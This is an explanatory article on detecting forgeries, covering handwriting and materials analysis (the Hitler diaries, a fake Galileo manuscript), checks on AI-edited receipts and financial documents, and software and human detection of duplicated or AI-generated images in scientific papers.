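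Of 5,200 opinions on authorship, two were wrong, an error rate of 0.04%, and 74% were inconclusive. On the forgeries, 99.9% of opinions were inconclusive, and the only two firm opinions were the two errors. Both came from a pair of examiners who had submitted joint answers, so they were effectively one mistake.

The examiners were much better at the narrower question of whether a signature was the product of copying or disguise. They answered yes for 95.6% of the forgeries and for none of the genuine signatures. They could not go on to call these signatures forgeries, because the owner of the genuine signature had also produced 21 signatures designed to look like someone else's forgeries. The examiners saw that most of these were unnatural too, but almost never said who had written them. A laboured signature on a contract may therefore be the work of a forger or of a signatory who was already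 planning to deny it.

This was a small test of one person's signature, with two forgers. *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015) reports a similar result for longer texts. Its 19 examiners made fewer errors than 26 laypeople and never called genuine writing a simulation.

None of these trials gave examiners a reason to expect a particular answer, whereas in casework a detective may mention that the suspect has confessed. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2020), by the Expert Working Group for Human Factors in Handwriting Examination, examined how bias can enter each stage of the work. A second examiner who does not know the first one's answer is a good safeguard. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, other examiners repeated a false identification only 7.9% of the time. Kukucka replied that such blind checks are rare in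 practice.

### Paper, ink and the Galileo manuscript

Tests of materials depend less on judgement. Many modern papers contain whiteners that glow under ultraviolet light, and two inks that look identical can look different under infrared. An examiner can use infrared to find a figure that someone added to a cheque with another pen. A matching ink is weaker evidence because thousands of people may have bought the same pen.

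Examiners can expose a forgery by finding a material that did not exist on the document's stated date. Suitable materials do not prove that a document is genuine, since forgers can find old paper. West Germany's Federal Archives announced that the Hitler diaries were fake on 6 May 1983, 11 days after *Stern* presented them to the press. Government scientists had found that the paper contained a whitener that manufacturers did not use until after the war. Archivists also found that the forger, Konrad Kujau, had copied much of the text from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes.

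The forger of the University of Michigan's Galileo manuscript chose his paper better. The single leaf seemed to contain a draft of Galileo's August 1609 letter presenting his telescope to the Doge of Venice, with notes from January 1610 on the moons of Jupiter below it. The university received it in 1938 and treasured it for more than 80 years.

Nick Wilding, a historian at Georgia State University, became suspicious of a manuscript leaf attributed to Galileo while working on a book about him. Fine Books & Collections' *Galileo Manuscript Forgery Unmasked* lists the letterforms and the uniform ink among the problems. Uniform ink would be odd if Galileo had written the leaf's two halves months apart, though he could have used the same batch. Wilding also told Discover Magazine that he wondered why the leaf was in Michigan rather than in the main archives in Florence.

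The watermark was stronger evidence. Papermakers form these marks in the sheet itself, so a later owner cannot easily add one. This one included the letters "BMO", for the Italian city of Bergamo. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Wilding asked the library to consult a reference book on old paper mills, and the librarian Pablo Alvarez found similar marks only from after 1770. No catalogue includes every sheet, so an earlier example could exist, but a gap of 160 years makes that unlikely. If the paper was made in the eighteenth century, a test for modern whitener would not have revealed a problem.

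When the university checked the ownership history, it found "no trace" of the leaf before 1930 and concluded that the forger was probably Tobia Nicotra, CBS News reported. A Milan court convicted Nicotra in 1934 over a fake Mozart autograph. The leaf was sold at auction in the United States that same year. According to the catalogue, Cardinal Pietro Maffi, the archbishop of Pisa, had authenticated it by comparing it with a Galileo letter he owned. Wilding discovered that Maffi had obtained Galileo documents from Nicotra, so the letter used for comparison was probably forged too, like the samples *Stern* gave its experts.

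Many genuine manuscripts have gaps in their ownership records because families lose paperwork, so a gap does not prove forgery. A forger can also fake a complete history by making old-looking letters and receipts to go with the main item. Ownership records are most useful when a third party, such as a library or an auction house, has kept them.

### Receipts, invoices and identity papers

In a digital document, the nearest equivalent to paper and ink is metadata, the information a file carries about itself, such as its creation date and the software that made it. If a bank statement from March has a creation date in June, an examiner should ask why. The reason is often innocent, because people download old statements and combine files. Metadata is also easy to alter, and taking a screenshot removes most of it. Metadata that shows nothing suspicious is therefore only weak evidence that a file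 is genuine.

A font can still suggest that a document was backdated if the font was released after the document's stated date. In 2017, Pakistani investigators doubted a trust deed dated February 2006 because it was in Calibri, which Microsoft released to the general public in January 2007. This evidence was arguable because test versions of Calibri had been available earlier. Fonts help less when a forger alters a genuine file and keeps its typeface.

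In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot that kind of alteration. They used AI agents to change the names, addresses and account details in 47 genuine financial documents, leaving the layout and the sums of money intact. Three experienced loan reviewers, who were not told that anything was wrong, made 132 judgements on the altered files. Only 14 (10.6%) included a concern that the researchers could trace to an edit.

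In all 14 forgeries that reviewers caught, they noticed identifiers that did not agree, such as two versions of an account number. They noticed the mismatch in 9 of 23 cases when it was within one file, but in only 5 of 78 when they had to compare files. They caught none of the 31 forgeries without a mismatch. They also complained about odd shading and transactions that looked cropped, but the genuine statements had the same features.

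Three freelancers paid $25 or $30 cannot represent the lending industry. The researchers included no genuine files, so they could not measure false alarms. Their lead author also works for Scam.ai, which has an interest in the problem. Still, the result is a good reason to have software compare account numbers across files, which is tedious for people.

Another consistency check is whether the numbers on a receipt add up. If the items come to $24.74, the subtotal should match, tax at 8.25% should be $2.04, and the total should be $26.78. Discounts and untaxed items can make a genuine receipt fail a crude version of this test, so the software has to account for them.

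In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed five AI models 935 AI-generated and 300 genuine receipts in February 2026 and asked them to check the appearance, arithmetic and details such as addresses. Thirty people rated the same images on appearance alone, typically in about 14 seconds each. The researchers counted a receipt as flagged if its realism score was middling or low.

| Judge | AI receipts flagged (sensitivity) | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
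|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People, on appearance | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Claude reported that the sum was wrong on 97% of the AI-generated receipts, and Gemini did so on 86%. The image generator had drawn plausible digits without calculating anything. The comparison is unfair to the people, who were not told to add anything up. Zhang and colleagues call the Claude model "Claude Sonnet 4", but the identifier they list is that of Sonnet 4.6.

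Claude looks like the best detector in this test, where three-quarters of the images were fake. But if 1% of the receipts in an expenses office were fake, about 12% of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with 26% of Gemini's, because Gemini raises a third as many false alarms.

Fakers can also correct the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by excluding every receipt that a model had caught on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, since Claude could still use clues such as implausible addresses. Newer generators may leave fewer such clues. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a later test of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, in which people identified altered documents correctly 50.1% of the time, about as well as guessing. AI models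 could not reliably spot the forgeries either. The forgeries were small edits to real documents, and an edit such as changing a date does not affect the arithmetic.

Software that looks for traces in the pixels has trouble with small edits. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on 4,061 receipts and forms in which AI had replaced one field. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random forgery a higher suspicion score than a random genuine document, so guessing would score 0.5. TruFor, a general detector of image tampering, scored 0.751. DocTamper, a detector built for documents, scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on the older kind of forgery it was trained on. GPT-4o scored 0.509.

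Wholly AI-generated documents are somewhat easier to detect, but still harder than AI-generated photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images. The best, DDA, caught 59% of AI-generated document images and 73% of AI-generated photographs. Detectors did better on areas dense with text than on blank paper, and training them on documents closed part of the gap between documents and photographs.

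Identity documents have more protection, at least when an official can handle the original. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, and concluded that they could copy the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. A border officer can tilt a passport to see the hologram, and can scan its chip, which holds data that the issuing country has digitally signed. A company that accepts a photograph of the passport can't do most of those checks.

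Some accountants are not worried about AI-generated receipts. "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me," one told ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountancy body. This is hard to interpret, because anyone who had been fooled would not know it. The same accountant argued, more convincingly, that expenses departments should have been reviewing claims properly anyway.

The most reliable check is usually to ask the supposed issuer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends confirming the source, the document's number and the underlying record through an authenticated channel, since a logo, seal or reference number in an image proves nothing by itself. For example, an examiner can look up the hospital's or supplier's telephone number independently rather than use the one on the invoice. Confirmation can still fail if the issuer keeps poor records or an employee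 is involved in the fraud.

Examining a document can also take more effort than a small claim justifies. Between November 2025 and January 2026, a man surnamed Yang ate at or ordered from restaurants in Shanghai's Yangpu district, then claimed that the food had made him and his girlfriend ill. He supported the claims with AI-made diagnosis certificates, medical records, electronic invoices and photographs of vomit. According to Qianlong's *当 AI 让造假门槛变低 我们还能分辨真假吗？* (2026), he threatened to complain to regulators and post bad reviews unless the restaurants paid. They paid him 2,500 yuan, and he tried to get more than 7,000 yuan on top of that. The court gave him a suspended four-month sentence and fined him 2,000 yuan.

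The restaurants were worried about their reputations, so the documents did not have to be perfect. The restaurants could sensibly have started with China's online services for verifying electronic invoices. The medical records were harder to check, since a hospital has good reason not to discuss a patient with a restaurant. But a restaurant could have asked Yang to have the hospital confirm the visit directly, and an honest customer could have agreed.

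The court said it would check suspicious evidence at its source, compare it with the other evidence in a case and call on technical experts. Ling Li of Fudan University told reporters that specialist tools can still find traces in even the most realistic AI fakes. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that a court should not rely on such tools to find them.

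## Finding reused images in scientific papers

Biologists often publish photographs as evidence, and a faker can save work by presenting an old photograph as the result of a new experiment. Image sleuths, many of them volunteers, look for this reuse. A reused image region is a trace of how the figure was produced, and it can be strong evidence because two separate experiments should not produce the same noise, specks and band edges.

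### Why coincidence is a poor explanation

Many of the disputed images are western blots, which show whether a sample contains a particular protein. A researcher places samples side by side in a gel and applies an electric current, which pulls small proteins through the gel faster than large ones. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest and makes it visible. *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* (Bucci, 2018) describes the resulting image as a rectangle with a noisy background and prominent spots, called bands, arranged in columns, called lanes. Researchers usually also blot a protein that cells make in steady amounts, such as beta-actin, as a loading control to show that every lane received the same amount of sample.

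Micrographs, which are photographs taken through a microscope, cause many of the other disputes. They usually show cells or a thin slice of tissue.

Two genuine blots from different experiments may well have bands in the same places, because the position of a band is part of the result. But the ragged edge of a band and the dust on the membrane arise by chance in each experiment. Suppose an image has three specks that fall at random on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. There are about 167 billion possible arrangements, so a second image with three specks has about a 1 in 167 billion chance of matching the first.

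That would rule out coincidence for two images in one paper, but not for two found by searching a huge database. A collection of 75 million such images contains about 2.8 quadrillion pairs, and about 17,000 of those would match by chance. With six specks per image, the expected number of chance matches falls to about 0.000002. Real specks are not perfectly random, but a larger search still requires more matching detail to rule out coincidence.

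Acuna and Xiang (2020), in *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse*, estimated how rare different visual details are in published figures. They took up to 500 distinctive points from each of 7.6 million figures and described the area around each point with 256 yes-or-no comparisons of brightness. Patterns were rarest in micrographs, more common in blots, and most common in printed text. A match between micrographs is therefore stronger evidence of reuse than a match between blots. Acuna and Xiang's method estimates how rare a pattern is, not the probability that an author reused an image.

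Even an exact repeat can be legitimate. One loading control can serve several panels from the same experiment, and a "merged" micrograph repeats the images it combines. But when one image represents two different experiments, at least one of the descriptions must be wrong, although the match does not show which one or why.

*RETRACTION* (2026), a notice in the *International Journal of Vascular Medicine*, reported that images from a retracted study of brain haemorrhage in rats had appeared in other articles by some of the same authors, with a different description each time. The publisher also traced loading controls to two more of their papers. The authors did not respond to a request for the original data.

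### Twenty thousand papers checked by eye

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016), the best-known survey of the problem, needed almost no special software. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik looked through 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All of them mentioned western blots, but she checked every kind of photographic image. When something looked odd, she adjusted the colours in Preview, a standard Apple program. Her two co-authors then examined each suspected duplication, and they counted a paper only if all three agreed.

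They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%. They sorted these papers into three categories, using the most serious problem in each.

| Category | Typical example | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | One loading control represents two experiments | 230 | 29.4% |
| Duplication with repositioning | Two micrographs overlap because someone shifted, rotated or flipped one | 356 | 45.5% |
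| Duplication with alteration | The same band or group of cells appears twice in one image | 196 | 25.1% |

A simple duplication is the easiest to explain as a pasting mistake, but it can also be deliberate, for example if the researcher never ran the control. Repositioning usually takes more conscious effort, but someone who photographs neighbouring parts of a slide and then mislabels one picture could produce an overlap by accident. Alteration is harder to excuse because someone has to copy a band into another lane. Bik and her co-authors said only that misconduct might be "somewhat more likely" in the last two categories, and that they could not determine intent.

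They also screened 2,425 other papers by researchers who had been first or last author on 559 of the problematic papers, and found duplications in 269 (11.1%), almost three times the original rate. This suggests that some researchers repeatedly prepare figures badly, whether through carelessness or dishonesty. An editor who finds one duplication therefore has good reason to check the same authors' other papers.

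Requiring all three researchers to agree should have kept false positives low, and they agreed on 90.4% of the papers that Bik had picked out. But they had no way to measure how many duplications she missed, and they did not look for images shared between papers. The rate also depends on what counts as a duplication. An earlier study reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, but many of those images represented identical experiments. Bik and her colleagues did not consider such duplications necessarily inappropriate, and found problems in 6.8% of the papers they screened from the same journals.

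A later study, *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018), found duplications in 59 of 960 papers in *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. The journal corrected 42 of these papers, retracted five and took no action on 12. The researchers, who included a former editor of the journal, concluded that most duplications came from errors in preparing figures. That is plausible, but a correction shows only that the journal accepted the authors' account and replacement image, not that the duplication was accidental.

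They also found that resolving a problem took an average of six hours of staff time after publication, but 30 minutes before it. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected images before publication, had the lowest rate in the 2016 survey, at 0.3%. The highest was 12.4%, at the *International Journal of Oncology*.

### How software finds a match

A careful reader can compare the images within one paper, but nobody can remember millions of images from other papers. Software can search those images in stages. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024) details one such system.

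It first extracts the figures from each PDF and cuts them into panels, the separate pictures that make up a figure. A detector trained on hand-marked examples finds the panels and sorts them by type, such as blot or micrograph. It leaves out labels and diagrams, which look alike in many papers and would cause false alarms. Later stages cannot recover a panel lost at this one. An earlier system, *SILA* (Moreira, Cardenuto and colleagues, 2022), recovered only 71% of the figures in its test papers.

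A neural network then turns each panel into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the whole panel looks. The software compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Panels that look alike should score close to 1. For each panel, the software shortlists the 400 most similar panels of the same type from other papers, then compares it in detail with no more than 300 of them. In the largest test, comparing every pair of the 37,661 panels in detail would have taken about 709 million comparisons. The limit of 300 per panel reduces that to 11 million at most.

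Two slices from different brains can look much the same overall, so a high similarity score is only weak evidence of reuse. The detailed comparison therefore uses local features, which are small, distinctive points, such as the corner of a cell, each with a numerical description of its surroundings. The software pairs each point in one panel with the most similar point in the other, but many of these pairs are wrong.

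The next stage, geometric verification, removes most of the wrong pairs. The software looks for a single combination of moves, such as a shift, a turn and a change of size, that brings the most points onto their partners. Points in a copied region all fit the same combination, which accidental pairs rarely do. If fewer than 20 points fit, the software discards the match. It also tries a mirror image of the panel, because SIFT, the standard method for describing points, cannot match reflections.

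The software then measures how much of each panel the matching region covers. If one panel is a crop showing half of another, the overlap is 100% of the crop and 50% of the original. If the overlap is at least 1% of either panel, a person decides whether the repeat is legitimate.

Authors and publishers routinely crop, resize and compress images, so the software has to detect reuse despite these changes, whether or not anyone made them to deceive.

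| Change | Panel extraction | Shortlisting by embedding | Local features and geometry | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Little effect | A large turn may push a true match down the list | Usually copes; reflections need a separate check | Harder to spot unaided, easy to confirm once aligned |
| Cropping | May leave a very small panel | The unshared part may hide the match | Works if enough points remain | Less detail to compare |
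| Contrast change | Can blur the border of a pale panel | Usually a small effect | Faint points may disappear | Reviewer can readjust the contrast |
| Compression | Can blur borders | Usually a small effect | Removes fine texture, and so points | May need the original file |

Loss of image detail can change an algorithm's result. *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection* (Koppers, Wormer and Ickstadt, 2017) examined two images from a retracted paper. The similar structures were visible by eye in both the journal's version and a portion posted on a blog. The algorithm easily aligned the blog's version but gave a different result for the journal's.

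A single paper can also contain reused images altered in different ways. *PLOS Biology*, in its *Retraction* (2023) of a paper on Alzheimer-like disease, listed one panel that matched another after a 180-degree rotation, one that matched after a reflection, and one whose lower right quarter matched part of a panel in a different paper after a rotation. The paper's authors had raised some of the concerns.

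### How well matching works

Cardenuto and colleagues tested their system on 121 papers that sleuths had already linked to one paper mill, mixed with 4,604 papers that had no known problems. The system flagged all 121, along with 21 of the others, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of about 99.5% and a positive predictive value of 85%. Most of the false alarms involved properly credited, freely licensed illustrations.

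The test was fairly easy because this mill had reused images heavily, and one detected match was enough to flag a paper. The system did much worse on individual blots, linking only seven of 18 in one group. Blots have soft edges and blurred backgrounds, so they contain few distinctive points.

Newer software has improved on these methods. In *BioTamperNet*, Nandi and Natarajan (2026) trained a neural network on artificial duplications and tested it on images from retracted papers. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.70 at detecting whether two images shared a region, compared with 0.44 for an earlier network called MONet and 0.14 for SIFT. For blots alone, it scored 0.67. It still outperformed the other methods after changes to brightness, contrast, compression and noise, but it wrongly flagged some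 repetitive textures, such as clusters of cells.

General-purpose AI models did poorly on a related task. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether two panels shared content and identify any changes, such as rotation or scaling. On a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong answers, GPT-5 scored 38% when the researchers had made one change and 17% when they had made three. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision had the highest average, at 45%. Naming every change is harder than noticing a copy, and newer models may do better.

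### One journal, with and without software

In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), Sholto David, a biologist and image sleuth, compared checking images by eye with using Imagetwin, a commercial program that looks for duplicates within a paper and in a large database of published images. Of 1,540 articles, 715 had relevant images. He examined these by eye first, then with the software, and found inappropriate duplications in 115 (16%). He missed 41 of the 115 by eye and found them only with Imagetwin.

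David's unaided search found 74 of the 115 known cases, or 64%. His true sensitivity was probably lower, because he and the software may both have missed some of the same duplications. If the software had found, say, 60 of his 74 without help, and the two methods' misses were unrelated, the best estimate of the total would be about 125 papers. But their misses are probably related, since faint blots are hard for both to check, which would make the true number higher still.

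A post on the blog Science Surf, *ImageTwin* (2023), called the study "pseudoscientific" because nobody knew the true number of duplications. Without that number, David could not calculate the software's sensitivity or specificity. The blogger also complained that Imagetwin was weak on western blots and that its paywall prevented outsiders from inspecting it. The blogger had worked with the company's founder and said the company had since cut ties. This may have influenced the criticism, but the point about the missing error rates is correct.

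False positives affect the software's speed as well as its accuracy, because a person has to check each one. The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024) reports that Imagetwin worked up to three times as fast as David. The blogger said it was 20 times as fast but produced many false positives. In their *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson asked for examples of these false positives. They also pointed out that David had judged the images alone at both stages, and that a second reviewer could have caught his mistakes.

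The study is still good evidence that software helps a skilled person find more duplications. It cannot show whether Imagetwin is better than other products, such as Proofig, which *Science* had chosen to check its images, according to the blogger.

### A review that turned into an investigation

In 2022, the Dutch researchers René Aquarius and Kim Wever set out to review animal studies of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke. Lius reports in *40 Percent of Stroke Animal Studies May Have Problematic Images* that Aquarius expected about 50 papers, but they found about 600. The papers described hundreds of compounds that worked in animals, yet doctors had no effective treatment for patients.

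In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) dropped their original question and checked the papers' images instead. They first looked at the blots in 80 randomly chosen papers, then ran all 608 papers through Imagetwin, software that compared the images with a database that grew to 75 million images. The company behind Imagetwin also compared the 608 papers with one another, in case the database lacked some of them.

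They initially marked 250 papers as suspicious, then cleared seven after contacting authors or editors or looking more closely, which left 243 (40.0%). Lius reported that in some of the cleared cases, authors resolved the suspicion by supplying raw images, and the publisher appeared to have caused the problem by altering unimportant parts of a picture for style.

Of the 243 papers, 239 had problems with images. In 133 of these, an image overlapped with one in a different paper, the kind of reuse Bik's survey did not look for. Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury* (2025) reported that some images had also appeared in studies of Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and lung cancer. The haemorrhage papers might have looked sound to a specialist who read only about strokes.

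Aquarius and colleagues argued that innocent errors were unlikely to explain such a widespread problem, and treated every case as possible misconduct that needed investigation. The pattern makes it unlikely that the problems in all 243 papers were innocent errors, but it cannot show which papers were fraudulent. The 40% figure also does not apply to biology as a whole, since the team investigated this field because its results already looked implausible.

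By the end of July 2025, publishers had corrected 55 of the papers, retracted 19, attached expressions of concern to seven and marked five as under investigation. They had taken no visible action on the other 157. Nine of the corrected papers still had image problems, so a correction notice is a weak sign that someone has checked the whole paper.

The true number of problematic papers is probably higher, because the researchers found some duplications by eye that Imagetwin had missed. They also mostly scanned whole PDFs, and scanning a high-resolution copy of a single figure can give a different result. Imagetwin is also becoming routine in literature reviews. In *Translational relevance of animal models available on brain arteriovenous malformations*, one author confirmed each of the software's flags, and the team reported a problem only if every author agreed it might be serious.

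### When there is no earlier copy

All these methods need two copies of the same material. If a researcher photographs two separate areas of one tissue slice and presents them as two different animals, the pictures share no region that software could match. Moreira and colleagues noted a similar gap when someone pastes part of an unpublished image into a figure, because the source is not available for comparison. Reused data can also escape detection when someone redraws it as a different type of chart, which leaves none of the original picture. *SciFigPlag-Bench* (2026), a test for detecting plagiarised figures, includes such cases. Bik told Lius that there are "many ways to cheat that would not leave traces".

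Generative AI makes this gap much larger. A faker used to need a supply of existing blots or micrographs, which encouraged reuse. Image generators can now produce a new picture for every panel, with its own specks and band edges. Searching a database, however large, cannot find the source of such a picture because it was not copied from an earlier image. Duplicate finders can still catch a faker who generates one blot and uses it for two experiments. *GAN-Blot* (2026) provides synthetic western blots for testing whether software can recognise generated images, which is a different task from finding duplicates.

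## Recognising images made by generative AI

A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match, so an examiner has to find signs of generation in the image itself, either by eye or with software that looks for traces of the generator.

### Why scientific images are easy to imitate

Generated street scenes often contain mistakes that any viewer can see, such as gibberish on a shop sign or a pedestrian with six fingers. Such mistakes can't appear in a western blot, which is a row of dark smudges on a grey background. The smudges also vary from one genuine experiment to the next. Blurred edges, smooth backgrounds and faint bands might look artificial in a holiday photograph, but *GAN-Blot* points out that they all occur in genuine blots.

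A tissue section contains more detail, but much of it is irregular texture. Recognising a misplaced cell takes training, and healthy tissue varies so much that even a specialist may attribute an oddity to the animal or the staining.

Diagrams are harder to fake than photographs because their parts have known shapes. According to AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026), journals retracted two papers in 2024 over AI-generated figures that showed structures no living thing could have. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also retracted a paper in April 2026 that contained a clinical image someone had altered using AI.

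Older methods of forgery also left more evidence than generative AI does. Chemistry World reported that materials scientists had used ChatGPT to make a convincing electron microscope image of "nano-cheetos", a material that does not exist, as a warning. Mike Rossner, an image integrity consultant, told the magazine that editing with Photoshop tends to leave stray straight lines and duplicated areas, which AI-generated images lack.

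### What people can tell by eye

*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of human judgement. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, to imitate stained sections of mouse kidney. In an online survey, 816 students at German universities each saw eight genuine and eight generated images and were asked to tell them apart. The 290 novices, who had never seen such images, were right 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 526 "experts" were right 69.3% of the time.

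Most of these experts were undergraduates who had studied tissue images, so an experienced pathologist might do better. Ten of them classified all 16 images correctly. If every expert had a 69% chance of classifying each image correctly, luck would have produced only one or two perfect scores, so a few people probably had real skill. On the other hand, everyone knew that some images were fake, which a journal's reviewers usually do not. Participants also found it harder to recognise fakes from a version of the generator trained on 15 genuine photographs than from one trained on three.

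Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether more experienced people could recognise images from a newer generator. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make altered versions of 52 blots and photographs of tumours from published studies, so that each experiment appeared to have the opposite result. They then showed the images to 24 researchers with PhDs and more than five years' experience, all active peer reviewers.

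| Judges | Fakes recognised (sensitivity) | Genuine images recognised (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Hartung and colleagues: novices | 55.4% | 53.7% |
| Hartung and colleagues: students with training | 69.4% | 69.2% |
| Luo and colleagues: experienced researchers | 38.5% | 61.5% |

The researchers accepted 61.5% of the genuine images as genuine and the same share of the altered ones, so their answers did not distinguish between the two. Because Luo and colleagues kept only alterations that had worked, usually after five to ten attempts, the result does not show how often the software succeeds. However, a faker can also discard failures. The study covers only two kinds of image, and its fakes were edits of real pictures, so better software alone may not explain the gap between these researchers and Hartung's students.

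*Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports a similar result from a survey of 250 scientists, in which experts told real microscope images from AI-generated ones only 40% to 51% of the time.

People with different training notice different faults. In *GAN-Blot*, generated blots were inspected by three experts (two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher) and by nine image-processing engineers who did not work with blots. The engineers missed 47.5% of the fakes made by ControlNet, a general-purpose generator, while the experts missed only 9.6%, probably because the engineers did not know what bands should look like. With a version of another generator, StyleGAN2, the engineers missed 57% and the experts 74%.

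The experts missed 81.3% of the blots from the GAN-Blot generator. But when asked about specific faults, they found an unrealistic structure or background in 44% of the same blots. So in at least a quarter of cases, they noticed something wrong and still did not call the image synthetic. This is understandable because real blots often look odd too.

*When expertise fails*, a study of 31 dermatologists, suggests that specialists may also need a reason to look for errors. Junior doctors spotted an AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a skin condition, more often than senior doctors. Once the senior doctors knew the picture was fake, they could name its biological errors. The study used only one fake image, so it is weak evidence about which group is better at spotting them, and errors are easier to explain in hindsight.

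### What detectors measure

Software can measure patterns too faint to see. Many generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it into a picture, which can leave a regular trace. *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* (Cardenuto, Mandelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example. Some older generators spread each value over three neighbouring pixels, then move along two pixels before placing the next. Along any row, the pixels alternate between receiving one contribution and receiving two. The same happens down the columns, and the result is a faint checkerboard.

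A Fourier transform can measure the checkerboard. It describes an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to very rapid ones, and gives the strength of each. A pattern that repeats every *p* pixels produces a peak at a frequency of 1/*p* cycles per pixel, so a checkerboard that repeats every two pixels produces one at 1/2, the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. Newer generators enlarge the grid in ways that avoid a visible checkerboard, but each new pixel is still a mixture of its neighbours, which can leave weaker peaks.

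The content of the picture can hide these peaks, so a detector usually removes most of it first. One simple method subtracts the average of a pixel's four neighbours:

residual = pixel − (above + below + left + right) ÷ 4

If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and its neighbours have 118, 121, 119 and 118, the neighbours' average is 119 and the residual is 1. Replacing every pixel with its residual removes most of the bands and leaves fine noise. Cardenuto and colleagues then divided the noise into patches and averaged the patches' frequencies. The edge of a band affects only a few patches, but a pattern left by the generator should be in all of them, so averaging makes it stand out.

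A detector can also measure texture by counting how often one shade of grey occurs at a set distance from another. Mandelli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) used distances of 4 to 32 pixels in *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*.

In all these methods, a person decides what to measure, whereas a trained classifier learns this from examples. Developers show a neural network many images labelled "real" or "generated" and adjust it until it separates them. Mandelli and colleagues tested a classifier trained on photographs and generated pictures of things like faces and animals on blots from four generators. Although its training had included no blots, its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 85% and 94%.

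A one-class model learns only from genuine images and flags anything too unlike them, so it doesn't need examples from generators that do not exist yet. However, it may also flag genuine images that are unlike its training set. Cardenuto and colleagues tested for this by training models on blots from published papers and testing them on raw laboratory files, and then the reverse. The best balanced accuracy was 86.5%. This is an upper limit because they used the flagging threshold that worked best on the test images, whereas an editor has to choose one without knowing which images are genuine.

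### Why detectors fail on new or altered images

These scores are for images from generators that are now old. *GAN-Blot* tested 120 versions of Cardenuto and colleagues' method on its own synthetic blots. The median balanced accuracy was 49.5%, no better than chance, and only four versions exceeded 60%.

They also tried six general detectors of AI images. One of them, Effort, flagged 19% of the synthetic blots that the researchers had checked for plausibility, but 29% to 34% of genuine blots, depending on their source, so an image it passed was more likely to be fake than one it flagged. Three other detectors rarely flagged genuine blots, but only because they labelled almost everything genuine, including at least 99% of the fakes.

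*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with newer generators. The researchers collected about 73,000 real scientific figures, including diagrams and experimental results, and made about 151,000 imitations with Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. Nine existing detectors, used without modification, caught between 0.2% and 15% of the imitations.

Retraining the detector Effort helped a great deal, but mainly with generators in its training data. After training on Nano Banana figures, it caught 98% of new figures from that generator but only 28% of those from GPT-image-1.5. After training on both, it caught 93% of the Nano Banana figures and 96% of those from GPT-image-1.5, with a specificity of 98.3%. That is accurate enough to be useful, but if 2% of the figures screened were AI-generated, only about 53% of those it flagged would be. It may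 also miss more fakes if they come from a generator that was not in the training set.

Ordinary handling can also destroy the evidence that an image was generated, and journals routinely compress and resize figures. JPEG compression shrinks a file mainly by discarding rapid changes in brightness, which hold many of the generator's traces. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it can shift or weaken a telltale peak in the image's frequency spectrum. It can also make neighbouring pixels in a genuine image depend on each other in a regular way, much as a generator does.

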